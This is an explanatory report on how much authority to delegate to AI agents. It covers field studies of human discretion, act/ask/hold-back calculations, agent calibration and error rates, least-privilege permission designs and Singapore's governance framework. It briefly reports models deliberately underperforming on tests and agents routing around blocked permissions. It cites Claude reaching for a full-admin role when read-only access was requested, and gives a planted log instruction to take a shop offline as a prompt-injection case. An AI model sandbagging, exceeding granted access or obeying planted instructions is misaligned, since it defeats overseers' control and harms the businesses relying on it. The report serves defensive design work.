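Another arrangement lets the agent act first and the principal intervene afterward. The principal will then step in only when the expected loss from an action outweighs the effort of reversing it. The principal's authority over an AI agent therefore depends partly on how hard the agent's actions are to undo. If a repair takes a day, the principal will tolerate any mistake that sets work back by less than a day.

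### What happened when organizations moved the limits

Several field studies have measured what people do with more or less discretion. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, to run an experiment with 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. The officers bought routine goods for public offices and normally needed a government monitor's approval to spend money. Some officers received more autonomy, including cash they could spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents a monitor could demand. Others received performance pay, some received both, and a control group received neither.

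Autonomy alone lowered the prices that officers paid by 9% without lowering quality. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Performance pay had little effect overall and worked only where the monitor did not cause delays. The right amount of discretion therefore depended on the monitor as well as the officers. Approval by a slow or obstructive monitor raised prices, although it was meant to protect public money. The officers bought standard goods whose prices researchers could compare, so the result is less informative about purchases whose quality is hard to judge.

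Discretion had worse results in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant over a green one. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when their applicant pools were similar.

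Some green applicants whom managers had passed over for yellow ones were hired later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. If managers had made these exceptions for good reasons, such as an impressive interview, the yellow applicants should have stayed longer. Length of stay is only part of what makes a good hire, but the result is still fairly strong evidence that many managers overruled the test through bias or error.

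The two studies are consistent with the theory. The procurement officers knew things about local suppliers that their monitors did not, while the hiring managers often knew less than they thought. Neither result supports a general rule that the people closest to the work should have more freedom.

Another problem with approval thresholds is that people adjust their behavior to stay below them. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examined a Czech policy that let officials choose which companies could bid for public contracts below a certain value. Contracts then clustered just under the thresholds. Officials could influence which contracts fell below them because the thresholds applied to a contract's anticipated value, which the officials estimated themselves. The paper linked this manipulation to a threefold increase in the probability that a contract went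 to a company able to hide its owners.

Bunching doesn't prove that the money was badly spent. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) compared Italian public works contracts just above and just below a value at which officials lost much of their freedom to choose bidders. Discretion made it more likely that the same company would win repeatedly, but the observed outcomes were no worse and may have been better. Repeat business can come from favoritism or from an official's knowledge of who does good work, and the contract's value alone doesn't show which.

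The Czech case is a reason not to let an AI agent supply the number or label that determines whether it needs approval. If an agent rates the risk of its own actions and only those it rates "high risk" go to a person, the agent effectively sets its own threshold. Even an honest agent could then act without needed approval if it tended to underestimate risk.

### Supervising many agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply several ideas from human organizations to AI agents. One is span of control, the number of subordinates that a manager can supervise effectively. They ask how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They don't give a number, but cite research on people showing that it depends on the goal and the field. Critical work justifies the expense of closer supervision, while routine work needs less.

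In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best number of people for a manager to oversee is always slightly more than the manager can comfortably supervise. The extra subordinates keep the manager too busy to interfere, which gives each worker more reason to show initiative. That benefit disappears if subordinates don't work harder when left alone. AI agents may not, so a company that overloads their supervisor may lose some control over them without getting more initiative in return.

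The second idea is the authority gradient, a term from aviation for a gap in rank or experience that makes people communicate badly. A senior pilot may give an incomplete instruction because the missing part seems obvious, and a junior one may notice a problem and keep quiet. Among AI agents, a capable agent may give a weaker one a task that is too hard for it. An agent may also fail to question a request, since models tend to agree with users and follow instructions. An agent's silence therefore isn't good evidence that the instruction was clear.

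Tomašev and colleagues also recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or executing a trade. This makes sense if the aim is firmer control from above, but it conflicts with their warning about subordinates staying silent, because a subordinate's doubts are most valuable when a task cannot be undone. Organizations could reconcile the two by giving the agent less power to act while encouraging it more to raise objections.

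The third idea is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. For current AI systems, Tomašev and colleagues define it as roughly whatever the model's safety training and system instructions don't prohibit. Their main concern is long chains of delegation. Suppose a user asks one agent to prepare for a meeting with a new supplier. That agent asks a second to collect "relevant customer information", and a third shares the resulting folder with everyone invited. Each request looks ordinary, but the supplier ends up with the customer list.

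Their remedy is for agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, then challenge it or ask a person to confirm. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction", but it is still an untested design goal.

### What changes when the agent is software

An AI agent has no salary, career or reputation of its own to protect, which removes some of the main reasons for giving people discretion. Aghion and Tirole noted that employees value control over their work, so a company can offer discretion partly in place of pay. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof mention that workers may dislike restrictions and punish the manager who imposes them. A tight limit on an AI agent should have little downside beyond the useful actions it blocks.

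The case for delegating to encourage effort is also weaker. If an agent searches equally hard whether or not anyone can overrule it, keeping the right to overrule gives the better result in the earlier example, 66% against 62%. Equal effort isn't a completely safe assumption, because Tomašev and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. But those experiments do not show that an agent would work harder if given more authority.

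An AI agent can be biased even if it has no personal ambition. Its training may have rewarded something slightly different from what its designers wanted, or its developer may have built in priorities that the company using it doesn't share. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested several models on 20 business decisions with two options each. For one openly available model, Park compared versions from before and after its developer trained it toward goals such as safety and honesty. The later version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

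Park calls the result "stacked delegation", because a company delegates to a system whose limits the vendor has already set. Some of those limits should be rigid, since a safety rule that gave way under commercial pressure would be of little use. But a company that rents a model can adjust only its own instructions and workflow, whereas it could retrain or replace a biased manager. An agent that selects the options and describes the trade-offs may also gain real authority, even when a person makes the final choice.

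The company may not know the size of the bias, or even its direction. In the equipment example, a $900 cap is a reasonable hedge against an agent that spends too much. If the agent has no bias, the loss from the cap is only 0.0003. If the bias is $300, the loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the ideal cap and 0.090 with no cap. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds more generally that when large errors hurt the principal disproportionately enough, the best policy is to give every agent the same cap, without trying to sort them by offering different terms.

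But the cap doesn't stop an agent from spending $100 too little, or from spending the right amount with the wrong supplier. Organizations often learn about a person's weaknesses by widening their discretion in stages, as hospitals do with trainee doctors. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a numerical version for AI, in which the final decision is a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and an established process's recommendation. The AI's weight rises or falls with evidence about its reliability. In mostly simulated tests, this method did best in most conditions, but a simpler rule that moved straight toward the established process did better when the AI was consistently poor. The method suits decisions about amounts, such as how much to invest, but not yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to send an email, because those can't be averaged.

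Copies of an agent also share their errors. Suppose 400 different employees each make one purchase and are equally likely to spend $100 too much or too little. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about $2,000. If 400 copies of one agent all overspend by $100, the total is off by $40,000, although every purchase may be within its limit. A limit that works for a varied group of people can therefore be too loose for copies of the same model. A single correction may fix all the copies at once, but the company has to find the error first. The hiring study could compare one manager's judgment with another's, but comparing copies wouldn't reveal an error they all share. The company would need to check them against a different model, a person or an independent record.

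Honesty could matter more than any of these differences. Advice performs badly in the standard example only because the employee exaggerates. If an agent with the same $100 bias reported θ truthfully, the principal could spend exactly the right amount on every job, with no loss. The only reason to delegate would then be to save the principal's time. A company that can verify its agent's reports therefore has a strong reason to ask for recommendations on large decisions and let the agent decide only those too small to be worth a person's attention.

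## Calculating when an agent should act, ask or hold back

Letting an agent decide only minor matters requires a way to tell which matters are too small for a person's attention. In decision theory, the answer depends on how likely the agent is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do and how good the reviewer is. Software designers were using an early version of this calculation in the 1990s.

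### Two thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing. If the probability was in the middle range, it asked the user whether to make one. If the probability was high, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

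The program could act or not, and the user might or might not want an appointment, so there were four possible outcomes. Asking the user added two more. The designer gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1, as in this invented example.

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is p, the expected value of acting is p, of asking is 0.6 + 0.3p, and of doing nothing is 0.8 − 0.4p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 86%, and acting is best above 86%.

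The thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone absorbed in other work, so the threshold for acting should be higher. It can be lower when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm.

LookOut also let users set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold set this way still implies a judgment about the harm and benefit of acting. For example, a rule to act at 90% confidence and otherwise do nothing makes sense only if a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. A company that applies the same 90% to calendar entries and bank transfers has assumed that ratio for both.

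Several of Horvitz's twelve principles make the choice easier by reducing the harm from a bad guess. One is to do less when uncertain, as LookOut did when it couldn't identify the day of a meeting and showed the whole week instead. An agent applies the same principle when it moves a file to the Trash instead of deleting it permanently.

### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

LookOut's users were reliable reviewers, because they knew whether they wanted an appointment. A manager who has to approve a database change may not notice that it is wrong. The calculation therefore needs the reviewer's catch rate, q, which is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops. Let p now be the chance that the agent's action is right, B the benefit if it is, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking. If the reviewer always approves right actions, the average results are:

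- Acting: pB − (1 − p)L
- Asking: pB − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c
- Holding back: 0

Asking is better than acting when (1 − p)qL is greater than c, meaning that the loss the reviewer prevents on average exceeds the cost of the review. The benefit B doesn't affect this comparison, because correct actions go ahead either way, but it does affect whether the agent should do the task at all.

Suppose an agent proposes to clear old records from a customer database. The action is 99% likely to be right and would save $500. If it is wrong, the company loses $100,000. A review costs $2 of someone's time. The table compares this case with one in which a tested backup reduces the loss to $100.

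| | Mistake costs $100,000 | Mistake costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −$505 | $494 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 90% | $393 | $493 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | −$371 | $492 |
| Hold back | $0 | $0 |

Without the backup, the agent should ask the better reviewer rather than act alone, even though the agent is right 99 times in 100. With the weaker reviewer, whose catch rate comes from a study of approvals, the company should forbid the action, because approval would still leave an average loss of $371. Asking is better than holding back only if the reviewer catches at least 51% of mistakes.

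With the backup, the better reviewer costs $2 and prevents an average loss of 90 cents, so the agent should act without review. This saves about a dollar per action, which matters mainly when the agent takes thousands of actions.

Two of the simplifications are easy to relax. If the better reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct actions, asking about the $100,000 case yields about $368 instead of $393. Holding back can also do harm, as when an agent delays an urgent security fix. If doing nothing would lose $600, asking is the least bad choice even with the weaker reviewer. Horvitz's version allowed for this by giving a separate value to failing to act when the user needed help.

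### Where the common escalation rule differs

Most published rules are simpler. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, has the agent escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a limit. *Think Before You Act* (2026), which proposes a way for agents to check rules before acting, also sends every irreversible action to a person, even if it appears to follow the rules.

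The following invented cases compare Roitman's rule with the calculation. The confidence threshold is 90%, the spending limit is $1,000 and a review costs $2. The reviewer catches 90% of mistakes, except in the last case.

| Proposed action | p | B | L | Common rule | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently delete a temporary cache | 99% | $5 | $10 | Ask | Act |
| Pick one of two folders for a receipt | 70% | $3 | $1 | Ask | Act |
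| Buy a returnable $1,200 laptop | 99% | $100 | $40 | Ask | Act |
| Change online prices overnight | 99% | $500 | $30,000 | Act | Ask |
| Clear the database, with the 13.6% reviewer | 99% | $500 | $100,000 | Ask | Hold back |

In the first three cases, the common rule only wastes a little of someone's time. The price change is more serious because the shop could sell at the wrong prices all night. None of the rule's conditions applies, since the agent is confident and spends no money, and staff can restore the old prices in the morning. In the last case, the rule relies on asking to make the action safe, which doesn't work when the reviewer misses most mistakes.

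The common rule does need less information, which is an important advantage. It is usually easier to tell whether an action is irreversible than to estimate what a mistake would cost. The irreversibility condition also works when the agent is wrongly confident, whereas an inflated p can make acting alone look best in the calculation. A company could reasonably use the common rule as a default and do the calculation for actions that are frequent or expensive.

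### Errors over a long task

Even a small error rate per step creates a high chance of at least one error over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 50 steps of a task right about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, gives a similar example of an agent that passes each of twelve checks 95% of the time but passes all twelve only 54% of the time.

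In one *SaaS-Bench* task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16 points out of 20 but dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20. It detected the error during the task and tried to correct it, but moved on without rechecking the bill, which would have shown that the date was still wrong.

Checkpoints reduce how much work an error spoils, though they don't make any single step more reliable. Suppose a perfect reviewer checks the 50-step task only at the end, and the agent starts again if anything is wrong. The agent will need about 83 steps on average. If the reviewer checks every ten steps and the agent repeats only the faulty block, it will need about 55. At $2 each, the extra checks cost about $8, so they pay off if a step costs more than 28 cents. At 99.9% reliability per step, they save only about two steps, so a step would have to cost nearly $4 for them to pay off.

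*When Should Users Check?* (2025) found the same pattern in a model of a 16-step image-editing task. When each step was at most 70% reliable, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step, and the number of checks fell sharply as reliability rose. The model minimized the time to finish, but where a step can do lasting harm, a check just before it may be more useful than several evenly spaced ones.

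A check can also make the work worse, because an automatic checker sometimes "corrects" steps that were already right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a formula that accounts for this. The checker catches a share q of errors and repairs a share r of those it catches. It also raises false alarms on a share f of right steps and damages a share d of those. If the reliability of each step was p before the check, it becomes p(1 − fd) + (1 − p)qr afterward.

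With p at 99%, q and r at 90%, f at 5% and d at 10%, the checker raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 60% to 71%. If it damages 30% of the steps it wrongly flags, the chance falls to 43%. That same checker would still help an agent that gets only 90% of steps right, because it would have more real errors to fix. A company should therefore retest its checkers when it upgrades the agent.

### Whether errors are independent

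In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), Wan, Nourian and colleagues at the software company Postman directly tested the assumption that errors are independent. They gave 19 models tasks in simulated web services, first as separate subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 completed about 95% of the separate subtasks, which under that assumption implies a 35% success rate on chains of 20. It actually completed 73%. Across all the models, the predicted success rate was 41% and the observed rate was 74%, excluding two families of tasks with many chains that no model could complete.

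Part of the gap comes from the grading, because a chain could pass without meeting every intermediate requirement. The gap probably also exists because models that could handle the early parts of a simulated service could usually handle the later ones. The results are good evidence against multiplying separate success rates, but they don't show how much of the gap is due to real competence.

They also show that a failed task is not always harmful. In 77% of the failures on the longest chains, again excluding those two families, the agent made all the required changes correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the simulated services. L is the loss from a harmful mistake, so a company that uses the overall failure rate for 1 − p may greatly overstate the risk.

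*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the opposite departure from independence. As tasks get longer, reliability falls faster than the simple model predicts. The paper attributes this to errors that tend to occur together, but that explanation is doubtful because clustering at a fixed error rate leaves more runs free of errors. Suppose 50 errors occur across 100 runs of 50 steps each. About 40 runs contain at least one error if the errors are independent, but only ten do if the errors come in groups of five. The faster decline suggests instead that later steps are harder or that the agent gets worse as it goes on.

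*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, finds moderate evidence that an agent gets worse after a mistake. It adds that a failure often begins many steps before anyone can see symptoms. A user who sees an error should therefore check the steps before it as well as the next one.

Requiring high reliability also shortens the tasks an agent can do alone. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they complete half the time. If the error rate per minute of work were constant, an agent that succeeded half the time on eight-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

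### Whether agents know when they are right

The easiest way to get p is to ask the agent. This works if the agent is calibrated, meaning that when it answers 80%, it is right about 80% of the time.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that another copy of the same model had correctly solved each of 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the solutions were correct. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77% when 22% were correct, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61% when 27% were correct. Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

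Newer models vary more in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on questions about invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. On its most confident answers, Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated when it had only the relevant documents, and about five percentage points too confident when it had irrelevant ones as well. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

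Even GPT-5.6 Sol's gap would affect many decisions. If a review costs $2 and catches 90% of mistakes, an agent that is 98% reliable should ask only when a mistake would cost more than $111. For an agent that is 82% reliable, the threshold is $12. An agent that is 82% reliable but believes it is 98% reliable would therefore wrongly act alone when a mistake would cost between $12 and $111.

Other tests are more encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions, two models had better confidence scores than the human tester, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. An underconfident agent asks too often, but in most work this does less harm than acting when it should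 have asked.

A company can correct steady overconfidence by replacing the stated 98% with the measured 82%. But it also needs the agent to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, a correct solution got a higher confidence score than an incorrect one only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A statistical correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2 Codex's average error, but the corrected scores were still little help in deciding which solutions a person should check. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures had generally improved on customer service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

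A model's estimates can also be too high overall but still show which problems it is more likely to solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 valid problems, its average estimate was 62%, but it settled only 10%. It settled 24% of those it had rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest. The estimates were useful for choosing which problems to try first, but far too high to use as p.

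Training can improve both abilities. Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for predicting whether its whole attempt at a task would succeed, in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* In a text-based simulation of household chores, the average gap between the model's confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to under 12. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An agent like this might hand over a difficult refund but miss its own mistake on an ordinary one.

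Asking a second model is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Before any work began on the programming tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' three models predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Sánchez also found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, though how strongly depended on the grading. A company that uses a model as the reviewer should therefore measure q on its own agent's mistakes.

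The safest way to estimate p is from a record of similar actions. Dixon's method of weighting an AI's recommendations keeps the AI's stated confidence separate from the reliability it has shown in past tests. But establishing very high reliability takes a long record. In the $100,000 database case, acting alone beats holding back only if p is above 99.5%. To be 95% confident of that, the company would need about 600 similar actions without an error.

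### Whether anyone can estimate the loss

A rough estimate of L is often enough. In the database example with the better reviewer, asking is the best choice for any loss between $222 and $493,000. A manager who guesses $20,000 when the actual loss is $200,000 will still make the right decision.

The estimate is harder when a few mistakes do far more harm than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this as common for agents, whose failures are mostly harmless but sometimes catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated customer service, where most rule violations were of low or moderate severity. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the rare severe cases.

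Suppose 999 of every 1,000 mistakes cost $50 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,050. But a company that has seen 200 mistakes has an 82% chance of having seen none of the expensive ones, and would then estimate L at $50. With p at 99% and the better reviewer, the company would let the agent act alone based on that estimate, when the agent should ask given the true average.

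Even the true average loss may be too low a value for L. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000, which is reasonable for a large company that makes many such decisions. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $100,000 should use a larger L.

A company that can't estimate its worst case can sometimes limit it instead. If the agent can change only a copy of the database, or can pay only with a card that holds $200, that restriction caps the company's direct loss without relying on a forecast.

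## Limits on what an agent can reach and spend

A payment card that holds only $200 limits an agent's spending even if an attacker takes control of the model, because the card issuer declines anything more. Other scope limits can work the same way if software outside the model enforces them.

### Giving an agent only what the task needs

Security engineers usually set these limits by the principle of least privilege, giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle in 1975, along with a rule that nobody should have access unless someone has granted it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that a newly installed coding agent, by contrast, can usually use the files, passwords and network connections of the person who runs it.

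*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to the list of tools an agent has, and also to each call, its arguments, the data that comes back and any work the agent delegates. For example, an agent that emails last month's invoices to a client doesn't need the payment system. It needs the email tool only at the end, and only for that client's address. It should see only that client's invoices, and a helper agent that just finds the invoices doesn't need the email tool.

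*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) combines most of the available limits in a design for agents that look after a company's servers. The servers run Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines. The design assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent.

Each agent has its own account instead of using an employee's login, so the company can trace its actions and shut it off separately. The tools store the passwords and never pass them to the model, so it can't leak them. When an agent acts for a user, the tools allow only actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. Otherwise an intern could get the payroll file by asking an agent that has access to it. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

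Code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that the system creates for one session. The sandbox contains no credentials for malicious code to steal and normally has no network connection through which that code could send data out. The agent itself can reach only its tools and the model provider. This still leaves a gap, because everything the agent reads goes to the provider.

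Budgets cap an agent's tool calls, its changes in a given period and its spending. They matter most when an agent gets stuck in a loop, which Podala Narasimha considers the most likely harm because it requires no attacker. An agent might keep restarting a program when the real problem is a faulty database, making the outage worse each time. After several failed repairs, the design stops the agent and calls a person. A cap on each action can't replace a cap on the total, since 40 purchases of $190 would each pass a $200 limit but cost $7,600 in total.

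Permissions can also expire. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that changes a time limit in one file and then makes a matching change in another. A fixed permission would leave the second file open for the whole run. The paper's system opens it only for the step that needs it.

### One request, from the agent to the server

Podala Narasimha traces a request that begins with an alert about errors in a shop's checkout service. The design uses two agents. A "reader" can't change anything and only examines logs, which may contain text from attackers. A "planner" proposes repairs but sees only the reader's summary.

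1. The planner receives the alert and asks the reader what went wrong.
2. The reader requests the logs through a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and all their tools. The gateway confirms that this agent may read them, and the reader sends back a summary.
3. The planner requests a restart of the checkout service. The gateway checks the agent, the tool and the tool's arguments against the company's policy. Restarts in the live system need approval, so it holds the request.
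4. An engineer sees the exact request, the reason for it and a preview of its effects, and approves it. The approval covers only this request and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else.
5. The gateway passes the request to a tool server, which holds the credentials for changing the system. The agents have no direct connection to it.
6. Kubernetes checks the request against its own rules and restarts the service. A log links every step back to the alert.

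Suppose an attacker plants a line in the logs telling any agent that reads it to reduce the checkout service to zero running copies, which would take the shop offline. If the planner requests this, the gateway rejects it because the tool may not set the number of copies to zero, although it may set other numbers with approval. If the gateway is misconfigured, Kubernetes rejects the request instead. Podala Narasimha worked through such attacks only on paper and reports no measured results.

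Whether a request needs approval depends on the action and the environment. Engineers try out changes in development, rehearse them in staging and serve customers from production.

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
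| Change the running system | Automatic | Notify people | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

Under the row for proposals, the agent can do most repairs without direct control of production. The agent writes up the change, a person accepts it, and the system keeps a history that makes the change easier to undo. Automatic reading is less safe than it looks because logs can contain customer data and planted instructions, so the design removes passwords and personal data from logs before an agent sees them.

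Layers of rules can also contradict each other. The design's sample gateway policy has no rule that allows restarts outside production, so it would block a restart in development, even though the table allows automatic changes there. This mistake is on the safe side, because the policy blocks anything it has no rule for.

### Handing work to another agent

An agent could escape its limits by asking a more powerful agent to act for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) prevents this by letting each agent pass on only permissions it already holds. The last agent in a chain may therefore use only permissions that every agent in the chain was given and that have not expired.

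Suppose a sales manager who can read and edit sales records asks a planning agent for a report. The planning agent gives a reporting agent permission to read the records. While it works for the manager, the reporting agent can't edit the records, because the planning agent didn't pass on that permission. It can open salary files when it works for the finance department, but not when it works for the manager, because the manager has no access to them.

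Tallam's system enforces this by attaching a cryptographically protected copy of the whole chain to the request. It treats any delegation that adds a permission as invalid, so no other policy can override the rule. The idea comes partly from macaroons, digital credentials whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The rule held in every trial of the core software, but Tallam has not yet evaluated the full system with live agents.

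*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that in three common coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, an agent that starts another passes on its own permissions. The new agent gets no more authority than its parent, but it can do everything the parent can, even if it only needs to read one file. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) attributes a similar problem to policies that cover a whole task, since these can't give two agents on the same task different authority. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), the planning agent instead issues a separate, limited delegation to each specialist agent.

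### How limits erode

Users can also undo careful limits by adding exceptions one at a time. In Claude Code, they can write allow-rules, which list commands the agent may run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python.

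A rule like `Bash(python:*)`, which lets an agent run Python scripts, allows nearly anything, because a script can delete files, upload them or start other programs. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, so the proportion of all users who had allowed almost any command was either about 48% or about 24%. Anthropic put the growth at roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

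Sixty-two percent of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic published these figures to support its switch to an automated reviewer, which ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is running. The figures don't show how many of these users ran the agent in a sandbox, where a broad rule is much less dangerous. Even so, they are strong evidence that many users' settings don't reflect a considered decision about what the agent should be able to do.

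*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that companies avoid disrupting a useful agent and plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do.

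*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict limits on networks, files and system privileges. The limits affected performance and cost differently depending on the model, and agents sometimes found another way to finish a task when the usual one was blocked.

### Whether agents can write their own limits

A company can avoid both broad rules and constant interruptions by setting new permissions for every task. Companies rarely do this for employees because it would take too long. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that it is practical for agents, because their tasks arrive as text that software can turn into a set of permissions. The software still has to work out correctly what each task needs.

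*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, a study from May 2026, tested whether models can identify which files an agent would need to read, change or run for each of 120 realistic tasks. People had reviewed the correct answers, and programs tested whether an agent could finish the task with those permissions and whether attacks would succeed.

Leading models often left out permissions that the task required and granted others that it didn't, including access to sensitive files. Telling a model to be more cautious would therefore reduce the unnecessary permissions but make it leave out more of the required ones. More reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own mistake, with some granting too much and others too little.

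Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then checked whether each entry was justified and how sensitive it was. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% among models that had been too strict, and made attacks less successful against every model tested.

The mistake also occurs in real work. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

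A company can check by experiment whether an agent needs each requested permission. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding task with all the requested permissions, then again from the same starting files with one removed. If the result still passes the same tests, the permission was probably unnecessary. Checking 20 permissions this way takes at least 21 runs, and a permission needed only in rare cases will look unnecessary unless the tests include such a case.

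### What Singapore's framework asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the current version (1.5) of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on May 20, 2026, and updated it on June 5. The framework advises organizations to give agents only the tools and data their tasks need, and to enforce those limits in software rather than through prompts. Where a limit is less reliable, it recommends adding monitoring or human review. It also says organizations should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and should run risky work such as code execution in an isolated environment.

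Each agent should have a unique identity, listed in a central register and tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Its authority should be narrow and non-transferable, and should expire after a set time or at the end of a session. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is reachable, the framework suggests refusing the action by default.

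In one of the framework's company examples, Dayos, an automation firm, sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the 60% that are low-risk, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments. In another example, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data privacy company, authorizes a payroll agent separately for each monthly run. The authorization lists the records the agent may use and caps the total payment at base salaries plus a margin, and special hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

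IMDA acknowledges that current access systems do not work well for agents, especially when one agent serves several people with different permissions. In October 2026, the government said that existing guidelines apply to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents, including the tools they use and the data they access (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*).

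### Permitted tools, unwanted uses

A cap on total payroll would stop an agent from paying everyone twice, but it wouldn't stop the agent from swapping two employees' salaries. The main weakness of access limits is that they can't distinguish wanted uses of a permitted tool from unwanted ones.

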